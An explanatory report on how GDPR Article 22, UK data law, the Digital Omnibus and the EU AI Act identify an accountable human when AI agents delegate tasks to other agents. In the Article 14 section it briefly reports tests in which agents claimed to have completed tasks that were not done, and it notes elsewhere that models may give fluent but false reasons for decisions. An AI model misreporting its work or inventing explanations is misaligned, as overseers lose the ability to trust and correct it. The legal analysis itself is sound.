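# Legal definitions of the accountable human when AI agents delegate to other agents

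## What it means to be accountable for a decision, and how agents delegate

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases, web browsers and payment services. Legislators wrote most of the rules for decisions by banks, drug manufacturers and hospitals on the assumption that a person or firm would answer for each decision. Five bodies of law apply this assumption in different ways: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records, financial supervision, and medical device law. When an agent does part of the work and delegates the rest to other agents, it becomes unclear whether anyone still fits the law's description of the accountable person, or whether that person could have changed the decision.

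*Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, by Artzt, a lawyer, and deVadoss, an AI researcher, argues that the law has fallen behind. They write that organisations can usually account for an outcome by pointing to whoever gave the approval or took the action, and that agents remove that person from the decisive step. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), states that existing law continues to apply and that a firm that uses agents remains responsible for complying with it. But the regulators share some of Artzt and deVadoss's concern, adding that it could become harder to establish who the responsible party is.

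### How a task moves down a delegation chain

A chatbot can look up a train time, while an agent can also buy the ticket. DRCF sorts AI services into five levels of autonomy, and the step from "assistant" to "operator" is the important one for accountability. An assistant proposes the next move and leaves the user to make it. An operator completes a bounded piece of work from end to end once somebody has authorised it, so the human approves the job rather than each act within it. In March 2026 the regulators placed most practical deployments at one of these two levels.

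A freight booking shows what happens when the operator delegates work. The example adds a manager at the top of an outline from *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents. Suppose a logistics manager needs cargo space and tells an agent to book it for no more than a certain fee. Having set a goal and a limit, she turns to other work.

Her agent is the orchestrator, which divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of delegation, describes the usual arrangement in products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The main agent has special tools for starting sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own instructions, a short list of permitted tools and a separate context window (the text that a model can take into account at one time), and sends its result back to the main agent. Anthropic's Claude Research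 product has a similar design. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, a lead agent analyses the user's request, devises a strategy and launches several sub-agents to search in parallel.

The separation has good engineering reasons, including speed, but it leaves a sub-agent with only the information the orchestrator passed on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how information can be lost when the orchestrator summarises the user's task and gives part of the summary to a sub-agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. In the freight example, the fee ceiling could be lost at one handoff and the manager's name at the next.

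Some of the sub-agents may belong to other companies. Here the orchestrator passes the search for space to a broker's agent, which passes the booking to a carrier's agent. Firms can connect their agents through A2A (Agent2Agent), an open standard hosted by the Linux Foundation that lets agents delegate sub-tasks to one another without sharing their internal memory. The foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use in supply chains, insurance and financial services. A company can support a standard without sending much work through it, so the figure of 150 is weak evidence of how common long chains are, though it does show that companies have a way to build them. In a worked example from the Agentic AI Foundation, a planning agent delegates a route to a vendor's agent "it has never met". A2A does not describe what the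 vendor's agent then does inside its own process.

Finally, the carrier's agent commits a port slot and agrees to fees above the manager's ceiling. The payment settles, and in practice nobody can reverse the commitment. The whole sequence, from the manager's instruction to the port slot, is a delegation chain. *RAILS* asks which agent's performance record should bear the breach, given that the carrier's agent exceeded the ceiling, the broker's agent chose the carrier, and the orchestrator chose the broker. The question has no settled answer. Whatever the answer, a court would have to look for the firms and people behind the three agents, because the agents have no money and cannot give evidence.

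Delegation chains can also stay within one company. DRCF cites the insurer Allianz, which uses seven specialised agents to process a single claim for spoiled food. The firm is easy to identify, but that does not settle which of its employees, if any, is accountable for how a claim is handled.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose a rule close to the centuries-old ones for subcontractors. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A holds B liable for C's failure, and B can seek recourse from C but cannot escape liability by blaming it. This rule needs an agreement at every link, but *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that chains of agents, unlike legal contracts, are produced by running software that repeatedly checks whether an agent has permission to act. The manager's firm and the carrier may have signed nothing with each other, and may never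 have known of each other. Tomašev and colleagues also doubt that a user could reasonably audit a sub-agent several links away, and they warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains.

### Four things that people call responsibility

The word "responsible" covers several different relations between a person and an outcome. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses in 1968, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, drew up a revised list with AI in mind. For comparing laws, it is enough to keep the following apart:

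- **Causing an outcome.** A storm can cause a flood, and a carrier's agent can cause an overspend, without owing anybody anything.
- **Having a duty to prevent it.** A lifeguard has this duty on a quiet day as much as on a bad one.
- **Having to explain it**, to a customer, a regulator or a court.
- **Paying for it, or taking the punishment.**

Four different parties could fill these roles in the freight example. The carrier's agent caused the overspend. The logistics manager had the duty to keep shipping costs within budget. Perhaps only an engineer at the broker, who can read its logs, can explain the booking. The manager's employer pays the bill. Such a split is ordinary, since employers and insurers routinely pay for other people's mistakes. Confusion starts when someone assumes that identifying one of these parties identifies the others. A log that shows which agent placed the booking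 settles the cause, but not who had the duty, who can explain the booking or who pays.

Being "accountable" usually means having a duty and having to explain how one met it. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, for example, the organisation in charge of personal data is responsible for complying with the law's principles and must be able to demonstrate that it complies, according to the summary in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts.

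Punishment requires more than that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list intention, foreseeability and control as the traditional conditions of blame, and a person who could neither have predicted nor avoided a harm has a legitimate excuse. In a large enough organisation, everyone may have such an excuse. Political theorists called this "the problem of many hands" decades before AI agents existed, and it already occurred in bureaucracies and corporations. Delegation chains add more parties and make it harder for each to see what the others did. Compensation requires less, because the law can order it without finding anyone at fault. Jenkins and colleagues note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product for no-fault liability. An injured person might therefore receive compensation even if no one was to blame.

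### Why a law might want a human being as well as a firm

A responsible firm is the organisation to which a law assigns a duty. A named individual is a human being whom a law, or a record required by law, identifies as answerable for a decision or function. The firm is the natural first choice to hold accountable because it has more money than its staff and remains after the person who made the decision has resigned.

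There are three reasons to name a human as well, and they are not equally strong. One is deterrence. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who design, regulate and operate a system have less incentive to prevent harm the more they can legitimately avoid blame. They quote a description of corporations as having "no soul to blame and no body to kick". The argument is philosophical rather than empirical, but it is plausible that a manager who may lose her career checks things she would not check if only her employer risked a fine.

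Another reason to name a human is that injured people need somebody to turn to. DRCF expects that consumers could find it harder to work out which organisation to complain to, or to exercise their legal rights, as interactions between agents grow more opaque. That is a real problem, but a firm could address it by providing contact details and replying to complaints, without strictly needing to name a human.

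Someone must also be able to stop the system, and a company can do that only through a person with the access and the authority. The Singapore government's guidance of January 2026 relies on this point. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* asks organisations to make humans "meaningfully accountable" by defining checkpoints at which a human must approve what an agent does. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the framework also advises tying agents to a supervising "human user or department". But a department has no career to lose, as a person does, and someone in it must still stop the system.

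There is also a case against naming individuals, because a firm can put a person into the process just to have someone to blame. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a human expert who lacks meaningful control over the outcome but absorbs the liability for it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. Naming such a person does not deter anyone who could have prevented the harm. The case for a named individual therefore depends heavily on what that individual can do.

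### The four questions

Whether a legal definition still identifies an accountable human comes down to four questions:

1. Does the definition pick out anyone?
2. Is it a human being?
3. Could that person affect the decision?
4. Can an outsider find out who it was?

None of them is unique to software. In 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people after flames spread through flammable cladding that builders had added during a refurbishment. The Construction Index reported the public inquiry's finding that everyone involved in choosing the wall materials thought someone else was responsible for the materials' safety. The architect told the inquiry that its role was to guide aesthetics. Dezeen quotes the finding that the architect, the main contractor and the cladding subcontractor had each failed to identify their own responsibilities for important parts of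 the design. According to Construction Management, the inquiry concluded that the main contractor "did not understand where responsibility for individual decisions lay", but still held that it bore considerable responsibility for the fire. The inquiry could identify responsible parties seven years after the fire, but when the panels were being chosen, there was nobody whom the firms recognised as responsible under their arrangements. A definition that identifies the responsible party only in hindsight can support compensation or punishment, but it does little to prevent harm.

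Suppose a tenant's boiler fails. Her lease makes "the landlord" responsible for repairs. That definition identifies a responsible party, but the party is a limited company. She can sue the company, but she can't learn from the lease which person decided to skip the annual service, and quite possibly no single person made that decision.

Whether a person had control over a decision is the hardest question to answer from paperwork. Suppose a site manager signs a certificate for the electrical work in a new house after plasterers have covered a subcontractor's wiring. He is a human being with the authority to refuse to sign, but he can't see the wires. The signed form would look the same if he had arrived two days earlier and checked them. Jenkins and colleagues say effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures to follow.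 Artzt and deVadoss add enough time to stop or correct an action before harm occurs. The manager lacks facts, but a person who supervises a delegation chain may lack nearly everything on the list because, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, the supervisor may see only the final output, another company may control the logs, and the agent may act faster than a human can review.

Finally, imagine that a courier leaves a parcel in the rain. The delivery company's rota shows which driver had the route, but the customer has only a tracking number and a website address. A particular driver was responsible and could easily have acted otherwise, yet the customer can't find out who it was. A regulator or a court can often compel the company to produce its rota, which a customer usually can't do, so the same definition may work for a regulator or court but not for a customer. With agents, there may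 be no equivalent of the rota if the only credential on record identifies a piece of software.

Each kind of evidence on these questions has limits. The text of a law shows whom legislators named, and enforcement decisions show whether a regulator has held anyone to it, but neither shows much about what the named person does day to day. A court judgment shows how one judge or panel allocated responsibility on one set of facts, and the disputes that reach judgment are unrepresentative because so many others settle. Experiments on human reviewers can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes under set conditions. This is the most direct evidence about control, although study volunteers have less at stake than employees who could lose a licence. Experiments and field data on agent systems can show whether investigators are able to trace an act to its source, but the results apply only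 to the systems and logs examined and soon go out of date. Until somebody tries them, proposed remedies show only what engineers and lawyers believe they could build.

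## GDPR Article 22: the controller and the human who can change the decision

The GDPR governs how organisations use information about identifiable people, and its Article 22 restricts which decisions about those people organisations may leave to software. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this restriction to a French statute of 1978 that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. An EU directive of 1995 extended the principle beyond the courts, and the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, adopted it.

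### What the article requires

Article 22(1) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), to give the GDPR its formal title, grants a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects him or her in a similarly significant way. Although the text calls this a right, nobody has to invoke it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition in principle, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

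Article 22 covers only decisions about a human being, so it does not apply to the freight booking described earlier, where the agents were choosing cargo space. If the broker's agent had turned down a self-employed driver because of his record, the driver might have a case. The decision must also have a serious effect. It can change someone's legal position, as cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit does, or it can have a "similarly significant" effect. The second category is vaguer, and the GDPR's preamble gives only two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. According to Rijo, most targeted advertising does not qualify.

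"Solely" is the hardest element to apply. If it meant that no human took part in the process, a firm could avoid the article by paying someone to press a button, so regulators and courts have had to work out how much human involvement is enough.

A firm may still leave a significant decision to software if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), a firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller", express a point of view and contest the decision. If a firm relies on an authorising law instead, that law must set out the safeguards.

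A human can therefore become involved at two points. If someone takes a real part before the firm decides, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. Otherwise, someone may step in afterwards because the affected person has asked. The article gives neither person a name, job title or personal duty.

The duty falls on the controller, which Article 4(7) defines as the natural or legal person, public authority or other body that, alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means of the processing. The controller can be a human being, such as a landlord who screens her own tenants, but for a bank or a ride-hailing platform it is the company.

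An outsider can usually find out which company is the controller, because a controller has to disclose its identity and contact details. It is harder to get the names of its staff. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, a customer wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The CJEU held that he had no general right to their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and even then the employees' own rights had to be weighed against disclosure. The GDPR also requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer and publish that officer's contact details, but the officer advises and monitors, and is not responsible for the decision.

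### How much human involvement is enough

In 2017 guidelines, European data protection authorities said that human involvement has to be meaningful, not just a token gesture. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the limited human intervention was little more than a symbolic act, so Article 22 applied. In the Ola case, it ordered the company to explain how drivers' earnings profiles and fraud probability scores affected the automated allocation of work. Uber could presumably have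 named the employees who handled the files, but that would not have helped it, because the court was examining what those employees had contributed.

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined two Uber companies €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint. The Dutch authority objected to temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and to temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR and that Uber will appeal, pointing to human reviews in its policies. Uber also disputes the scale. It told reporters that 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in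 2021, and that it no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

The fine shows that Article 22 can be enforced against a firm. It is less useful for distinguishing real review from token review, because the authority found no human intervention at all. The authority's draft guidance, on which it consulted in March 2025, covers that distinction in more detail. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that, under the draft, assessors must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it. A firm whose reviewers had agreed with the algorithm ten thousand times in a row would therefore need to explain why, even if their contracts allowed them to overrule it.

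Delegation makes the information part of the test harder to meet. An employee at the top of a chain who sees only the orchestrator's final summary is not considering all the relevant data, however senior she is. Whether her review counts as meaningful is untested, but under the wording of the 2017 guidelines it probably doesn't, at least where the omitted material could have changed her mind.

### Controllers and processors along a chain

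Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to sort applications for a flat. A software company runs the agent, which sends applicants' payslips to a third company's sub-agent to extract the figures. The letting agency is the controller because it decided to process the applicants' data and chose the purpose. The software company is a processor, a party that handles personal data on the controller's behalf. The third company is a sub-processor.

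Article 28 regulates this arrangement. The controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and a contract must bind each processor to the controller's documented instructions. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation, either specific or general, to bring in another processor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must announce any change so that the controller can object. The processor must impose the same data protection obligations on the sub-processor, and it remains fully liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them. This existing law is close to the rule that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agents.

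The rule is also designed for companies that choose their suppliers slowly. An orchestrator that selects a vendor's agent halfway through a task leaves the letting agency no chance to object. The agency could approve a list of vendors in advance and limit the orchestrator to it, but this gives up some of the flexibility that made agents attractive. If nobody does this, the agency is still the controller but is in breach of Article 28, and an applicant still knows whom to pursue.

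Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaches the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. If the payslip company keeps the documents to improve its own product, for example, it becomes a controller for that use. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, says a processor may make technical choices, such as the brand of software, but not decide essential means, such as which data to use, whose, and for how long.

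The case is harder when no company chose what the agent did. Suppose the sub-agent is told to verify an applicant's income and also searches her social media. Software cannot be a controller, and neither the letting agency nor the payslip company asked for the search. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the report on agentic AI by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, warns that agents may seek out new personal information without a person's knowledge or reuse old information for new purposes. Like the DRCF, the ICO says the organisations' obligations stay the same. Developers and deployers may lack full control over an agent's behaviour, but they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

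This locates responsibility in the decision to deploy the agent, which seems right for identifying a responsible firm. It works less well for identifying a person who could have affected the outcome for this applicant, because whoever approved the deployment, perhaps a year earlier, never saw her application.

When two firms decide on purposes and means together, Article 26 makes them joint controllers and requires a transparent arrangement dividing up their duties. Whatever the arrangement provides, the affected person may exercise their rights against either firm. Joint control has limits. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the CJEU held that a shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data later. By the same reasoning, a firm whose agent hands data to another firm's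 agent may be responsible for the handover but not for the third or fourth step after it. These limits matter less for compensation, because Article 82 makes each controller or processor that bears any responsibility for the damage liable to the injured person for all of it. The companies can then divide the cost among themselves.

### SCHUFA: when the upstream score is the decision

In the CJEU's leading case on Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), two firms each had a reason to say the other had made the decision. The case is usually called *SCHUFA*, after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but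 withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information, and that its contractual partners made the decisions.

The administrative court in Wiesbaden recognised that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, while the lender would owe her one but lack the information to give it. The CJEU agreed that this would allow Article 22 to be circumvented and leave "a lacuna in legal protection", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It held that the automated calculation of the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

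The CJEU's holding depends on a factual finding that an insufficient score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", a phrase Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes from the judgment. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it was not obvious that a score is a decision at all, and the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders behaved.

An orchestrator can take the lender's place. The letting agency's agent, for example, asks a tenant-screening firm's agent to score applicants out of a hundred, and rejects everyone below sixty. The screening firm uses its own database and method, so it is likely to be a controller itself, as SCHUFA was. On the CJEU's reasoning, the firm makes an Article 22 decision when its agent issues the score. It needs one of the three exceptions, and if it relies on contract or consent, it must have a human who can intervene. This helps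 the applicant because the firm that must answer her has the information behind the score.

This remains true even if an employee at the letting agency confirms each rejection, because the test is how strongly the agency draws on the mark. She may follow it in almost every case. A human at the end of a chain therefore doesn't necessarily take the earlier steps outside Article 22, and a firm whose only reviewer is there may need to move that reviewer to an earlier step.

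SCHUFA fits other chains less well. Whether the screening firm falls under Article 22 depends on what its customers do with the mark, which the firm may not know, particularly if its agent answers requests from orchestrators it has never dealt with. The form of the output could also matter. The CJEU ruled on a probability value, whereas a sub-agent may write that the applicant's employment history looks unstable. A court would probably extend the rule to written assessments, because the concern about circumvention applies equally to them, but the CJEU has not yet ruled on the question.

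The hardest case is a chain in which no single output is decisive. Suppose the orchestrator combines reports from six sub-agents on income, references, identity and so on, and none of them alone would have led to a rejection. The agency then draws strongly on the six reports together, but not on any one of them. Read literally, SCHUFA applies to none of the six suppliers. The letting agency is then the only decision-maker, and it has a duty to explain reports whose workings it cannot see. This is the gap the CJEU was trying to close.

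### The explanation that a person can demand

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what a person can demand to know about an automated assessment. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her finances insufficient. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court held in October 2019 that this was inadequate. The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and more than five years after she had won, the CJEU was still considering what she was entitled to.

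The court ruled that the controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using her data to reach the result, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula alone is not enough. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a firm cannot refuse outright by invoking trade secrets and must instead submit the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

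The word "actually" could cause problems for agents. The Austrian court's appointed expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. A credit score has all of these, but a chain of language models has no such list of factors, and a model asked why it rejected an applicant can produce a fluent reason that played no part in the rejection. A truthful account would need records of what each agent received and returned. The ICO observes that splitting work among several specialised agents can make it much harder to understand what data a system uses and where it makes its decisions.

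Even a complete explanation would only tell CK how her score was produced. She could challenge the score, but nothing in the judgment entitles her to the name of a person at Dun & Bradstreet.

### The British replacement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have applied since 5 February 2026. These articles reverse the default, so a firm may make significant decisions by automated means if it provides safeguards. It needs an exception only if it uses special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

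Unlike the EU text, Article 22A puts the test for human involvement in the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful. Article 22C contains the familiar safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention by the controller, and a way to contest the outcome. Like the EU text, these provisions do not identify who the human is.

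The change gives the human who intervenes afterwards more to do, because firms can automate more decisions without fitting them into an exception. It also makes the position of upstream suppliers less certain. SCHUFA was decided after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it.

The ICO says that AI agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. It considers it essential to identify one or more controllers, and adds that suppliers should put good governance in place before selling their systems, since ordinary users can't be expected to do so. It acknowledges that organisations may be unable to monitor a growing number of agents and may need "supervisor agents" to do it. A supervisor agent might catch errors that a tired employee would miss, but it cannot provide the human involvement that the law requires.

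### The proposed EU rewrite

The EU text may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the half on the AI Act is already law, while the half on data protection is still under negotiation. The Commission wanted to rephrase Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to settle a dispute by specifying that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

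The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the first change and were more receptive to the second. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council's explanatory note of April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a later text that preserves the prohibition and its limited exemptions but accepts the Commission's point about contracts in its preamble. This concession is larger than it looks, because a lender with a hundred capable loan officers could still argue that automation was necessary, and its customers would then depend on their right to human intervention after a refusal.

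Two smaller changes in the April text are relevant to delegation chains. Processors would share the duty to build data protection into their systems, so the companies that supply agents would owe that duty directly. The controller alone would still answer for determining purposes and means. Organisations would no longer have to give the supervisory authority their data protection officer's contact details, but they would still have to publish them.

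The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, according to its press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Tomas Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, concentrates on the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies and does not mention Article 22, so the April note is better evidence of the direction of the talks than of the mandate's final wording. Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Meanwhile, Article 22 still applies in the EU as adopted in 2016.

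## The EU AI Act: provider, deployer and assigned overseer

The half of the Digital Omnibus that is already law amended the AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act belongs to the same family of product safety laws as the EU's rules on toys and pressure vessels. The Act regulates systems based on the purpose for which their makers supply them, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR regulates decisions about people.

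Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that product. It can also be high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit, education and policing. "Agent" is not a legal term in the Act, but Nannini and colleagues show that an agent easily meets its definition of an AI system. The freight agents described earlier would probably not be high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, so this section follows a supermarket chain that uses one to rank applicants for jobs in its shops.

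None of the Act's high-risk duties apply yet. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. As a result, no regulator has fined a firm for neglecting these duties, and no court has interpreted them. This section therefore relies on the Act's text, draft guidance and academic argument.

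### Provider and deployer

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or other organisation that builds an AI system, or has one built, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer is any person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

If the supermarket buys its recruitment agent from a software company, the software company is the provider, the supermarket is the deployer, and neither is a human being. A self-employed recruiter who used the same agent would personally be the deployer. If the supermarket built the agent itself, it would be both provider and deployer, because a firm that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use also counts as a provider.

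The provider has more duties than the deployer. It must design the system to meet the Act's requirements, assess whether it does, and register it in an EU database. An outside body must check that assessment only in limited circumstances, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight, monitor the system, and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. A rejected applicant should therefore learn that the supermarket used a high-risk system, and she can look for its provider in the database.

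Many agents are general-purpose products whose sellers don't describe them as tools for recruitment or any other particular use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, treat such a product as high-risk if the seller's materials present it as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the seller's own examples promote it.

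The Commission also holds that human involvement does not remove high-risk status. This follows from the Act, whose oversight rules expressly cover systems that only make recommendations to a human decision-maker. The supermarket can't avoid the Act by having a manager approve each rejection.

The guidelines are not binding, and Gardhouse and colleagues still described them as a draft in July 2026. Their general part does not mention agents, although the rule on general-purpose products would cover many of them. As of early 2026, Nannini and colleagues had found no guidance from the Commission's AI Office specifically on agents. The Commission's help desk called its thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

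Neither the Act nor the general part of the guidelines settles whether an orchestrator and its sub-agents are one system or several. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. A sub-agent that turns CVs into a table might qualify, but one that scores the applicants would not. If the work were split up, the recruitment agent as a whole would still not be exempt, because it ranks people, but the supplier of an important part could have hardly any duties under the Act. Nannini and colleagues find little help in international standards. A draft standard on human oversight assumes a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer, and a published standard on impact assessment has no method for tracing the people whom a sub-agent affects indirectly.

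### What the overseer must be able to do

The Act does require human beings to watch over high-risk systems, though it has no single word for them. The overseer, as this report calls the role, is the natural person to whom a deployer assigns human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that natural persons can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. "As appropriate and proportionate", the system must enable the overseer to:

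- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

This describes control much more fully than Article 22 of the GDPR does, and it puts the burden on the firm that designs the system. In principle, if nobody can stop an agent safely, the provider should redesign it before selling it.

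A delegation chain makes several of these abilities hard to provide. Suppose the supermarket's agent asks another company's agent to check applicants' employment history, and that agent emails their former employers. An HR officer at the supermarket can override a ranking before the rejection letter goes out, and she can stop the supermarket's agent. But she can't unsend the emails, and she probably can't stop the other company's agent. She may also receive false reports. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the underlying system showed otherwise.

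Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that Article 14 rests on the naive assumption that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse it. Somebody must anticipate the events that should trigger an automatic kill switch, and a rollback requires a safe earlier state to return to. Nannini and colleagues, who are more hopeful about engineering, argue that the agent should wait for human approval if an action is irreversible and the remaining risk would be unacceptable. The software could pause only the steps that depend on that action and continue with the rest. This would suit the employment check, where the agent could keep sorting other applications while it waited for approval to send an email. Pausing would work across companies only if the other company's agent also waited.

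The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people. This is the Act's clearest requirement to record which humans took part in a decision. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

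### What the Act leaves open about the overseer

For other high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A junior clerk who isn't allowed to reverse a ranking doesn't meet this standard, nor does a senior manager who has never learned how the agent works. The requirement for overseers remains in force, although the Omnibus weakened a separate duty for all firms, which now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

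Gardhouse and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they argue that deployers need not carry out the oversight measures that providers specify, and that the monitoring duty requires only passive observation, plus suspension of the system when a risk arises. Article 26(1) obliges deployers to follow the instructions for use. Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which presupposes that they will implement those measures. Still, a deployer's duty is only as demanding as the instructions, and a provider that wants to sell to busy supermarkets has some reason to require little oversight.

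The Act does not make the overseer personally liable. It regulates "operators", which Article 3 defines as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, and its penalty rules apply to them. An employee who oversees a system for her employer is none of these. If she overlooks an absurd ranking, any fine under the Act would fall on the supermarket.

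The Act does not give the HR officer immunity, so she could still face discipline at work or a claim under national law. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer may become a "liability sponge", much like a moral crumple zone. If her employer gave her no time, training or authority, she can argue in her defence that it breached its own duty under Article 26 before she made any mistake.

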